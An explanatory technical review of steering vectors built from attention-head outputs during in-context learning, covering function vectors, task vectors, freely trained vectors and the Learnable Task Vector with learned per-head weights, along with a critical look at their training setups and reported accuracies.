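# Steering vectors built from in-context attention-head outputs with learned weights

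## How in-context examples are turned into a steering vector

Researchers add a steering vector to a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing a prompt, to change the model's behavior without changing its parameters. For example, one vector might make a model answer in French, and another might make it reply to every word with its opposite, without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

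There are two standard ways to obtain a steering vector. Extraction means running the model on prompts that already produce the desired behaviour, recording the activations (the intermediate values of the computation), and averaging or subtracting them. Free training means starting from an arbitrary vector and adjusting every entry by gradient descent until the model gives the right answers. Some newer methods combine the two to produce a hybrid vector. They take pieces from activations, then train a weight for each piece, the choice of pieces, or the extracted vector itself. People build hybrids partly in the hope of getting near the accuracy of free training, and partly because weights attached to identifiable parts of a model could reveal which parts carry the task.

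The material comes from in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, illustrate it with the prompt "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →", which a capable model completes with "decrease". The two worked pairs are demonstrations, and "increase" is the query. Nothing in the prompt names the task of finding antonyms, so the model can only get it from the demonstrations. (The term has a second use. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, point out that some researchers measure in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a long text, which turns out to be a different phenomenon. Work on steering vectors uses the few-shot sense.)

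*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations add computation and memory use to every inference, since both grow with the length of the prompt, and that a single vector that encoded the task would remove this overhead.

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed that a model's early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$ that does not depend on the query, and that the remaining layers apply this vector to the query $x$ to produce the output $f(x;\theta(S))$. In one test, they gave the model demonstrations of one task while injecting a vector from another. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that turned them into gerunds, the model produced the correct gerund 95% of the time. For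 two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the injected vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. These results make it reasonable to look for a vector that carries the task, although the tasks tested were simple ones with one-token answers, and more complex tasks may well need more than one vector.

### The residual stream and the output of one head

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of length $d$ for each. Every layer adds something to that vector. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out in detail. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. At the last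 token of the prompt, layer $\ell$ performs the update

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ out of $J$. Unrolling the recursion gives the final state as a plain sum: the original embedding of the token, plus every MLP output, plus every head output. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters on which researchers ran many of the experiments in this field, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 head outputs enter that sum.

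A single head output at the last token $N$ is

$$a_{\ell j} = W^{O}_{\ell j}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,W^{V}_{\ell j}\,h^{(i)}_{\ell-1}$$

with $h^{(i)}_{\ell-1}$ the residual stream at token $i$ on entry to the layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Reading from the right, the matrix $W^V_{\ell j}$ compresses the state of each token into a short vector, often of 64 or 128 entries. The attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to one, mix these short vectors into one. The matrix $W^O_{\ell j}$ then expands the mixture back to length $d$. Textbook presentations instead stack the short vectors of all heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same computation: cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum of separate head outputs.

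An MLP works on one token at a time, so information about the demonstrations can reach the last token only through attention heads. Every head output has length $d$ and joins the same sum, so a researcher can average each head's output over many prompts, add up the averages, and put the result back into the stream as if another head had produced it.

### Extracting a function vector

Most hybrids start from the extraction method that Todd, Li and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They began with a cruder experiment, averaging the whole hidden state at the last token of many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J to prompts that held a query and no demonstrations (zero-shot prompts), and the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The hidden state therefore does encode the task somehow, and the rest of their procedure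 finds the attention heads that put it there.

For a task $t$, they collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly, and average the output of every head at the last token:

$$\bar a^{t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Averaging across prompts should remove the effect of particular words and leave what the prompts have in common, which is the task but also the template and the typical kind of answer.

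Next they corrupt the prompts by shuffling the labels. The antonym prompt above might become "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →". The layout still shows the model what form its answer should take, but the pairs no longer demonstrate a consistent mapping. The model gives the right answer $y$ a lower probability on such a prompt $\tilde p$, though usually not zero, because some tasks can still be guessed from the words alone.

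Then comes the causal test. While the model processes a corrupted prompt, Todd and colleagues replace the output of one head with that head's mean from the clean prompts, leave all the other heads alone, and record the change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If restoring one head raised the probability of "decrease" from 0.05 to 0.12, its CIE on that prompt would be 0.07. A head's average indirect effect is the mean of these differences over each task's corrupted prompts, then over all tasks. The GPT-J experiment used 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks. Each of the model's 448 heads needs its own run on every prompt, which takes about 200,000 forward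 passes (448 × 25 × 18).

The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the heads with the highest average indirect effect, a set they call $\mathcal A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{t}_{\ell j}$$

The ranking averages over tasks, so $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task and only the means change. They add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a zero-shot prompt, about a third of the way up the model: $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$. The settings and average accuracies over six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense, plurals) were as follows.

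| Model | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Layer | Zero-shot accuracy | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 9 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 15 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 26 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model gets right when it sees ten demonstrations, so 57.5% means a bit more than half of what GPT-J can do by in-context learning. Removing this filter changed the results little. On the same GPT-J tests, adding the averaged hidden state instead of the function vector gave 9.5%, which is good evidence that selecting particular heads helps. The function vector's results on GPT-J also varied widely by task, with 83.2% for capital cities and 19.7% for the past tense. It had hardly any effect on a few tasks outside the six, including synonyms and sentiment.

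### Choices fixed by hand

Written as a sum over all heads, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{\ell,j} w_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{t}_{\ell j},\qquad w_{\ell j}\in\{0,1\}$$

with ten ones and 438 zeros in the case of GPT-J. No loss determines these weights. The procedure fixes which heads get a one, it gives all of them the same weight, and it sends the whole sum to one layer.

The cutoff of ten heads is a judgement call. Todd and colleagues chose it because accuracy on most tasks levelled off around there, though on some tasks it kept rising. For larger models, they scaled the number of heads roughly with model size. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2%, and in their ablations few-shot accuracy did depend mainly on heads selected this way. A deeper problem is that scoring heads one at a time ignores dependencies between them, as Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) object in *Task Vectors, Learned Not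 Extracted*. Two heads that supply the same information could both score highly, although the second adds little once the first is in the sum. Two heads that have an effect only in combination could both score near zero.

It is also possible that no small set of heads is enough. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) built function vectors for six tasks on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and found that accuracy closely tracked the indirect effects of the top 20 heads. Both were high for the capital cities task and low for detoxifying a sentence. They suggest that attention heads alone may not encode tasks like detoxification, in which case better weights on heads would not make the method work.

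Saglam and colleagues object to equal weights, arguing that heads surely contribute to different degrees and that setting most of them to zero risks losing many small contributions. The procedure measures each head's influence but uses that number only to rank the heads. The objection is plausible but unproven, since mean head outputs already differ in length, and an influential head may simply produce a longer vector. Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text when they changed the strength of the whole function vector. This suggests that the natural scale of the sum matters, but it doesn't bear on whether the heads should have different relative weights.

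Some evidence supports adding the vector at a single layer. Todd and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at early and middle layers and close to zero at late ones, which they take to mean that later layers have to process the vector before it has an effect. They justify summing head outputs from different layers by citing evidence that neighbouring transformer layers can be swapped with little change. But the best layer seems to depend on the task. When Brumley and colleagues added copies of the function vector at several layers, accuracy fell on word-level tasks such as antonyms. On detoxification and on turning negative reviews positive, moving the vector to a middle layer improved performance by about 10%, and using two middle layers improved it by up to 21%.

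### The task vector and the In-Context Vector

Two other extracted vectors often serve as baselines. One is the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. They run a prompt containing demonstrations and a dummy query, then take the whole hidden state of the arrow token after the query at one layer, which they choose on a development set. Replacing the arrow token's hidden state at the same layer of a zero-shot prompt with this vector keeps about 80–90% of the accuracy of in-context learning.

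Liu and colleagues' In-Context Vector is the principal direction of the differences in activations between paired negative and positive examples of a behaviour, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. Brumley and colleagues describe the method as adding this vector at every layer and token position, with an adjustable strength.

The performance of such baselines depends heavily on the task and on tuning. In the zero-shot comparison by Brumley and colleagues, function vectors did better on all four word-level tasks, and In-Context Vectors did better on both tasks that called for a change of tone or content. On capitalisation, the unmodified model scored 28.8%, the function vector 97.1%, and the In-Context Vector either 25.9% or 66.5%, depending on the format of the demonstrations. A low score for In-Context Vectors in another paper may therefore reflect the format of the examples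 as much as the method.

### Free training

Yang and colleagues skip extraction altogether. Their complaint about the vectors above is that all of them depend on how well the model happens to represent the task in its activations, so they train a vector $\theta$ directly, with the model's parameters frozen, to minimise

$$-\log p(y_q \mid x_q,\theta,\mathbb L,\mathbb P)$$

where $x_q$ is a zero-shot query, $y_q$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb L$ and $\mathbb P$ are the layers and token positions at which they add the vector. In the simplest case this is one layer and the last token, and gradient descent adjusts all $d$ entries of a single vector. For answers longer than one token, they average the log probabilities over the tokens. No demonstration enters the loss, only labelled queries. They call the result a "Learned Task Vector"; "freely trained vector" is the less confusing name,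 and in their tests it was more accurate than the function vector at every layer.

### Four questions for every method

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds that even pure extraction methods vary widely in where and how they take the vector from the model. Hybrids also differ in how they are trained, and two with the same name may have little else in common. Four questions are enough to tell them apart.

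The components are the demonstration-derived vectors that the method combines into its result, and they limit what training can achieve. If a method only reweights the 448 mean head outputs of GPT-J, it can only produce combinations of those 448, even if some other vector would have a lower loss.

A method may learn a weight for each head, a few numbers per layer, a selection of heads, or every entry of a vector initialized from an extracted one.

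Training the vector requires a choice of loss and prompts. The choice of prompts matters because a prompt with shuffled labels still shows the form of the answer, while a zero-shot prompt does not. In tests by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J with the same function vectors scored 90.8% on shuffled prompts and 57.5% on zero-shot ones. A vector trained on shuffled prompts may therefore never have to supply the form of the answer.

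A vector's injection site is the layer and token position where a method adds it. A method can use one site, as with the function vector, or add a separate vector at every layer. Using more sites gives the method more chances to alter the computation.

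## Learning one weight for every attention head

The Learnable Task Vector of Saglam and colleagues keeps the function vector's components, the mean outputs of attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The function vector gives each head a weight of one or zero. The Learnable Task Vector gives each head a weight found by gradient descent, and it builds a separate vector for every layer:

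$$v^t_\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{t}_{\ell j},\qquad w_{\ell j}\in\mathbb R$$

The notation is that of the function vector, except that the weights can now be any real numbers, including negative ones. The method adds all the vectors during the same forward pass. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ normally does to the residual stream at the last token, the modified stream is

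$$h'_\ell = F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) + v^t_\ell$$

so each layer starts from a state that the vectors below it have already changed. GPT-J gets 28 vectors, built from 448 weights.

### Why the weights differ and why layers don't share heads

Saglam and colleagues drop equal weights because they expect some heads to contribute more than others. A stronger reason to train the weights is that training adjusts all 448 together against a single loss, so each head's weight depends on what the other heads already contribute. Scoring heads one at a time ignores this dependence.

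Limiting each layer to its own heads needs more justification. The obvious alternative is to let every layer use every head in the model, which would take 28 × 448 = 12,544 weights for GPT-J. Saglam and colleagues reject this because it would require too much computation. This is their weakest reason, since 12,544 weights are very few next to the 6 billion frozen parameters that the gradient has to pass through anyway.

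They also argue that the hidden state at layer $\ell$ already contains the processed output of all earlier heads, so adding those heads again would be redundant and would complicate learning. This is partly right. A vector added at layer 3 is still in the running sum at layer 9, so the means of early heads reach later layers, but only with the weight they received in their own layer. Using the outputs of later heads at layer $\ell$ would conflict with the order in which a transformer computes, but function vectors work even though they mix heads from different layers without regard to that order.

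The Learnable Task Vector is not a generalisation of the function vector. Setting ten weights to one and the other 438 to zero does not reproduce the function vector, because each of the ten means would enter at its own layer, while the function vector adds their sum at layer 9. So even perfect training does not guarantee that the Learnable Task Vector will match the function vector on the training prompts.

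### Training on shuffled prompts

For a language task, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 correct prompts with five demonstrations each, run them through the frozen model, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Multiply the averages by the current weights to get one vector per layer.
3. Draw a batch of prompts with shuffled labels, run the model on them with the vectors added, and compute the loss on the right answers.
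4. Backpropagate through the model and update the weights, leaving the model's parameters alone.

The loss is the cross-entropy over a batch of $B$ shuffled prompts $\tilde p_i$ with right answers $y_i$:

$$\mathcal L(w) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p\left(y_i \mid \tilde p_i;\, v^t_1,\dots,v^t_L\right)$$

Since the vectors are linear in the weights, the derivative for a single prompt has a simple form. Let $g_\ell$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after layer $\ell$, at the last token and with all effects on later layers included. Then

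$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_{\ell j}} = g_\ell^{\top}\,\bar a^{t}_{\ell j}$$

A head's weight rises when adding more of the head's mean output would lower the loss. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all 448 weights, without a separate run for each head.

The full training nevertheless takes much more compute than extraction. Saglam and colleagues report about 120,000 iterations for language, on a dataset of 10,000 samples per task. Their main text gives a batch size of 256, but their appendix gives 32. Even with the smaller batch, 120,000 steps of 132 prompts each add up to almost 16 million prompts for one task. Ranking GPT-J's heads took roughly 200,000 forward passes for all tasks at once. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation can take a lot of time and resources.

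The training settings probably account for much of this computation. The initial weights come from a standard normal distribution, so a typical weight starts at a size of around 1. Training uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate per step, so moving a weight from 1 to 0 would take some 20,000 steps. Random initial weights are also a strange choice, because setting them all to zero would start training from the unmodified model, and setting them all to one would at least start it from an equal-weight sum in each layer. The weights have no regularisation or bounds, and training stops when the validation loss has not fallen for 50 steps in a row.

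### Why train where in-context learning fails

On a correct prompt, the model can often find the answer from the demonstrations, so the loss is already low and weights near zero would do almost as well as any others. Shuffling the prompt removes most of that help, so if the loss falls during training, the added vectors must have caused it. Saglam and colleagues describe this as isolating the causal contribution of the weights.

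That reasoning is sound for the vectors as a whole, but it falls well short of showing that the learned weights approximate the "true" weights the model itself uses to represent a task, which is the stated aim. Minimizing cross-entropy favors any weights that make the right answer more probable, whether or not the model combines its heads in a similar way when it learns from demonstrations.

Shuffling also does not completely block in-context learning, because some pairs stay correct. A random shuffle leaves an average of one item in its original place, however many items there are, so with five demonstrations about one pair in five stays correct. More pairs stay correct in tasks with few labels, because a demonstration can receive an identical label from another one. For example, shuffling the labels of three positive and two negative film reviews leaves an average of 2.6 reviews with the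 right label.

The wrong pairs withhold information and also point the model towards wrong answers. The weights may therefore partly learn to make the last token disregard the demonstrations, which would not help on a prompt that has none. Shuffled prompts also still show the form of the answer. For both reasons, zero-shot accuracy tests whether weights trained this way transfer to prompts without demonstrations.

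### Regression needs a different way to block learning

Saglam and colleagues wanted a method that works beyond language, so they also apply it to prompts made of numbers. Each prompt lists inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which are vectors of 20 numbers, and follows each input with the value $f(x_i)$ of an unknown function. The model must predict $f$ at a final query. In the simplest function class, $f(x)=c^{\top}x$, and the coefficient vector $c$ defines the task. The other classes are linear functions with mostly zero coefficients and small two-layer neural networks. The models are tiny versions of GPT-2, with 9.5 million parameters, 12 layers and 8 heads per layer, trained only on such prompts.

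Shuffling the values doesn't work for a model trained only on linear functions. In the antonym task, shuffling removes only the pattern that links the pairs, and the model can still process each word's meaning. The linear-function model, however, was trained only on prompts where some $c$ fits every pair. With 40 shuffled pairs and 20 unknown coefficients, there is in general no such $c$, so the model's errors would reflect the unfamiliar kind of input as well as the missing information.

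They block learning through prompt length instead. The models represent each position in the prompt with a learned positional encoding. Training stopped at 41 examples for the linear classes and 101 for the networks, although the models have encodings for 101 and 201. A query after the 56th example therefore lands on a position whose encoding has never been trained, and accuracy deteriorates. The weights are trained on these overlong prompts to minimise the squared error

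$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\tilde M\left(p_i \mid v^{f_i}_1,\dots,v^{f_i}_L\right)-f_i(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $\tilde M$ is the prediction of the model with the vectors added, $f_i$ is the function behind prompt $p_i$, and $x_i$ is its query.

I'm not sure this loss measures how well a vector represents the task. All the pairs in an overlong prompt are correct, and the first 40 or so sit at positions the model handles well, so the information about $f$ is still available. A vector could lower the error by undoing the effect of an unfamiliar position on the last token, without carrying any information about $f$. Saglam and colleagues stress that they are not trying to solve the problem of long prompts, but squared error does not distinguish this correction from a representation of the task.

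The paper is also inconsistent about the learning rate. Its main text says that language tasks used a lower rate than regression, but the appendix gives 0.00005 for every experiment. The main text's version is more plausible because regression training lasted only about 2,000 steps. At the appendix's rate, a weight could have moved by only about 0.1 in that time, which would leave the trained weights close to their random initial values.

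### One set of weights for many functions, or one for each task

The two settings share a formula but differ in how they use it. In regression, every prompt in a batch has its own function. Saglam and colleagues train on a fixed collection of 25,600 functions, with a fifth held back for validation, and use the same 96 weights for all of them. Only the head means change from one function to the next, because they come from prompts that demonstrate that function. The weights can therefore capture only what the whole class of functions has in common. To use them on a new linear function, one runs the model on examples of it, averages each head's outputs, and multiplies the averages by the trained weights.

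Each language task gets its own weights. The head means then barely change during training, apart from sampling noise, so each layer's vector depends only on the weights. The 448 weights could therefore hold information about the task themselves. For example, they could select whichever combination of head outputs happens to favour French words, even if no single rule for combining them would work for other languages.

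Low error on unseen functions suggests that head outputs hold the function in a form that fixed weights can read out, although the doubt about positional repair remains. High accuracy on antonyms shows only that some weighted sum of the heads' mean outputs on antonym prompts is a useful vector. Supporting the stronger claim for language tasks would require training weights on one task and applying them to the mean head outputs of another.

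### What the constraint costs

The Learnable Task Vector has 16 weights in each layer of GPT-J, while a freely trained vector has 4,096 entries per layer, the width of the residual stream. Over all 28 layers, the freely trained vectors have 114,688 trained numbers, 256 times as many as the 448 head weights. A freely trained vector at a single layer still has about nine times as many trained numbers as all the head weights combined. On the small GPT-2 models, there are 96 head weights, compared with 3,072 numbers for freely trained vectors. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, trained 196,608 parameters on these models.

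Fewer parameters cannot buy a lower training loss. Write $A_\ell$ for the matrix whose columns are the mean outputs of the heads in layer $\ell$, so that the layer's vector is $v_\ell = A_\ell w_\ell$. Now take freely trained vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ at the same layers and the same token. For any choice of head weights, free training could set $\theta_\ell = A_\ell w_\ell$ in every layer. The hidden states would be identical, and so would the loss. Every solution open to the constrained method is therefore open to free training as well, and the best losses satisfy

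$$\min_{\theta}\mathcal L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L)\;\le\;\min_{w}\mathcal L(A_1w_1,\dots,A_Lw_L)$$

The constrained vector could do better in practice for two reasons. It may generalise better, because learning only 448 numbers leaves less room to fit accidents of the training set. This should matter most when labelled examples are scarce. Gradient descent may also end far from the best free vector, while the inequality compares only the best vectors in each family.

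The constraint does change the path of training. A plain gradient step with step size $\eta$ moves a free vector by $-\eta g_\ell$. The same step on the head weights moves the layer's vector by $-\eta A_\ell A_\ell^{\top} g_\ell$. This movement stays within the combinations of the 16 head means, and it is largest along directions where the means are long or where several of them agree. If those directions are also the useful ones for the task, training has a head start. (Adam rescales each weight's step, so the formula is only a rough guide to the actual runs.)

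The argument requires the same injection sites, prompts and loss, and published comparisons often don't meet those conditions. The simplest freely trained vector of Yang and colleagues changes one layer and is trained on zero-shot prompts. It can point in any direction, but it cannot directly change the other 27 layers, so neither family contains the other. Regression is another exception because the matrices $A_\ell$ change with the function, while a single freely trained vector stays the same. To contain the Learnable Task Vector for a whole function class, free training would need a separate vector for each function.

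### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and two heads, with mean outputs $\bar a_1=(1,0,0)$ and $\bar a_2=(1,1,0)$, and the ideal steering vector is $u=(0,1,0.5)$.

The equal-weight sum is $(2,1,0)$. It differs from $u$ by $(2,0,-0.5)$, a distance of $\sqrt{4.25}\approx 2.06$. The best weights are $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$, which give

$$-1\cdot(1,0,0)+1\cdot(1,1,0)=(0,1,0)$$

and miss $u$ by 0.5. No weights can do better, because neither head has anything in the third dimension. A freely trained vector can equal $u$ exactly.

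Head 1 gets a weight of −1 only because head 2's output includes an unwanted 1 in the first dimension, which subtracting head 1 cancels. Head 1's mean output is at right angles to $u$, so its best weight on its own would be zero. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that head 1 works against the task. Finding out whether a head suppresses the right answer requires intervening on that head, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) does by changing the demonstrated rule and testing whether each head supports or opposes the answer.

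Ruling out negative weights would make the fit much worse in this example. The best non-negative choice is $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0.5$, which gives $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and misses the target by about 0.87.

In GPT-J, the unreachable part could be much larger, because the 16 head means of a layer span at most 16 of its 4,096 dimensions. If the ideal vector pointed in a random direction, on average only 0.4% of its squared length would lie in that span. The method therefore depends on the ideal vector lying much closer to the span than a random vector would. This is reasonable to hope for, since the means come from a model that is performing the task. Using the distance to one ideal vector is also a simplification, because many different vectors may lead the later layers to the same answer, and the weights have to produce only one of them.

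### Later methods with trained head weights

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, train one weight per head on the same kind of component. They average each head's last-token output over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations each. On a zero-shot prompt, they then mix this average with the output that the head produces by itself:

$$a_{\ell j}\;\leftarrow\;(1-\beta_{\ell j})\,a_{\ell j}+\beta_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{t}_{\ell j},\qquad 0\le\beta_{\ell j}\le 1$$

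Mixing adds $\beta_{\ell j}(\bar a^t_{\ell j}-a_{\ell j})$ to the head's output, so a weight of zero leaves the output unchanged and a weight of one replaces it with the mean. The Learnable Task Vector instead adds a multiple of the mean to the output. The term that mixing adds depends on the query through the head's current output, $a_{\ell j}$. A fixed vector cannot reproduce this in general, so the containment argument does not apply here.

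Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so it needs 1,024 weights. Park and colleagues compute each weight by applying a sigmoid function to an unbounded number, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. They start every weight at 0.5 and train the unbounded numbers for 400 steps with cross-entropy on zero-shot prompts, at a learning rate of 0.2. They report that 30 to 50 labelled examples are generally enough. Saglam and colleagues used 300 times as many steps to train fewer than half as many weights, and this difference supports the suspicion that their training took so long largely because of the settings they chose.

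On 57 tasks from the function-vector work, their method reached 90.0%, compared with 33.2% for the function vector, 76.8% for ten demonstrations in the prompt and 86.8% for LoRA. The comparison with ten demonstrations somewhat favours their method, because training can use far more labelled data than the prompt contains.

Other researchers have found smaller gains. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, ran the method on 12 classification benchmarks. The trained head weights beat the function vector by 12.5 points on the small Qwen3.5-0.8B and by 4.4 on Llama-3.2-3B, but by only 0.1 on Gemma-2-27B. On the two larger models, ordinary in-context learning was more accurate than either. (The results also include a method abbreviated "LTV". This is the Linear Task Vector of *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*,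 which applies one linear map to the hidden state and has no head weights. Elsewhere in the same paper, the abbreviation refers to the Learnable Task Vector.)

Park and colleagues' weights could take any value between zero and one, but most ended up close to either end of that range, with roughly half of the heads on each side. Rounding the weights to exactly zero or one lowered accuracy on the 57 tasks only from 90.0% to 88.9%. So the function vector may be limited less by weighting its heads equally than by using so few of them. I treat this as suggestive, since a high learning rate tends to push a sigmoid's output towards zero or one, and mixing may favour all-or-nothing weights more than adding does.

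They also ran a test close to the missing transfer test, using translation. They kept the head means from English–German translation but used the heads selected for English–French. Accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 68.2% using the heads selected for English–German. So heads selected for one task can also work for another, at least when the tasks are closely related, with the means supplying the specific language.

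There is some theoretical support for mixing as well. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that demonstrations change a head's output in exactly this form. Let $r$ be the share of attention that a head gives to tokens outside the demonstrations, and let $a'$ be the output it would have if it attended only to those tokens. Then its actual output is

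$$a = r\,a' + b$$

where $b$ is the part that the head reads from the demonstrations. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, they shrink the rest of its output to 30% and fill the gap with their own content. The identity holds for every input because attention weights sum to one. Xiong and colleagues compute $r$ and $b$ from forward passes, average them over examples, and apply them to zero-shot prompts without any training. Their $r$ is a head weight with a definite meaning, which a weight trained only to raise the right answer's probability lacks.

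Woo and colleagues replace the single weight per head with a linear map plus a constant for each layer. They record how the demonstrations change the layer's attention output at every token of a query and its answer, then fit the map and constant to predict that change from the head outputs without demonstrations. Ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, gives the solution in closed form, so no gradient has to pass through the model. The fit targets the effect of the demonstrations on each layer, whereas the Learnable Task Vector targets only the final answer. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, the method was more accurate than the trained mixing weights on all three models above, by between 1.0 and 2.8 points. However, it needs a full matrix for every layer and no longer provides a small set of per-head weights that might be interpreted.

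## Results of learned head weights on language and regression tasks

Saglam and colleagues tested the Learnable Task Vector on 15 language tasks with GPT-J, a 2021 model, and on three classes of numerical functions with their small GPT-2 models. On language, it beat the extracted vectors they tried in all but one comparison. On regression, it restored most of the accuracy that the models lose on overlong prompts, though the reason is less clear.

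### Accuracy on 15 language tasks

The tasks cover antonyms, synonyms, translation into French and Spanish, five kinds of factual association (such as the sport an athlete plays), news topics, film-review sentiment, multiple-choice questions, and identifying the person, location or organisation named in a sentence. The competing methods are the function vector, the In-Context Vector, Hendel and colleagues' task vector, and the State Vector. The State Vector refines the task vector by averaging hidden states over several demonstrations. An answer counts as correct if its first token is right, and the scores include queries that no method answers correctly.

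Four tasks show the range of results (accuracy in %):

| Task and prompt | GPT-J alone | Function vector | In-Context Vector | State Vector | Task vector | Learnable Task Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, zero-shot | 0.0 | 23.4 | 40.2 | 24.4 | 25.4 | **53.5** |
| English–French, 5-shot | 52.0 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | **75.4** |
| CommonsenseQA, zero-shot | 10.2 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 21.7 | 22.0 | **41.0** |
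| CommonsenseQA, 5-shot | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.5 | **21.1** |
| Sentiment, zero-shot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **10.9** |
| Sentiment, 5-shot | 74.6 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 77.1 | **94.5** |
| Location in a sentence, zero-shot | 6.6 | **37.9** | 26.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Location in a sentence, 5-shot | 23.4 | 43.4 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 41.9 | **57.4** |

The Learnable Task Vector scored highest in 29 of the 30 evaluations. The exception was zero-shot location extraction, where the function vector led by more than 10 points. Averaged over all 15 tasks, zero-shot accuracy was 24.5% for the function vector, 31.1% for the In-Context Vector and 41.2% for the Learnable Task Vector. With five demonstrations, the averages were 53.3%, 55.2% and 65.6%.

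Saglam and colleagues count 19 evaluations in which their method is statistically ahead of all the others. The published margins give the same count if the method's score only has to exceed the top of every competitor's 95% confidence interval, a rule that ignores error in the method's own score. A standard test for the difference between two independent scores accounts for error in both and leaves about 14 wins. The method still has a clear overall advantage, but many of the individual wins are within the margin of error. On English–French with five demonstrations, for example, it leads the task vector by 0.4 points.

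The "256 random seeds" behind each score are 256 test prompts, not 256 training runs. The margins therefore reflect the chance of drawing easier or harder queries but not differences between training runs, which could matter because the weights start from random values. A few of the State Vector's margins also look wrong. For example, the paper reports 21.7% ± 1.1 on CommonsenseQA, but 256 right-or-wrong answers at that accuracy would give a margin of about 5 points.

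Test items may also overlap with training items. Saglam and colleagues assembled 10,000 samples per task, but the sentiment dataset has only 1,167 reviews and the antonym dataset 2,398 pairs, so many items must appear more than once. They describe no separate test set for the language experiments. Overlap would matter less here than for a method with more parameters, since 448 weights can store little about thousands of word pairs, but it would still favour the only method trained on these items.

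### The five-shot prompts probably had shuffled labels

Saglam and colleagues write that they shuffle labels in the language domain to weaken in-context learning, and they don't say that the five-shot tests are an exception. The five-shot rows therefore may not show the vector improving ordinary in-context learning with good demonstrations.

The scores also suggest that the demonstrations were shuffled. GPT-J alone names the organisation in a sentence 21.9% of the time with no demonstrations and 16.8% of the time with five, but correct demonstrations should not lower its score. Adding the function vector raises the five-shot score to 50.8%, which would be a very large gain if the prompt already showed the task correctly.

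If the labels were shuffled, the five-shot tests use the same kind of prompt that the head weights were trained on. Some of the five-shot advantage could then come from learning to disregard misleading pairs. The table would also lack GPT-J's score with correct demonstrations, so readers could not work out how much of ordinary in-context learning the vector recovers.

The zero-shot tests are more informative, and they show that the weights often transfer only in part. The sentiment score falls from 94.5% to 10.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between "positive" and "negative", so GPT-J must usually be producing some other word. The score for naming an athlete's sport drops similarly, from 89.5% to 16.0%. In both tasks the answers come from a short list, which even wrongly labelled demonstrations reveal.

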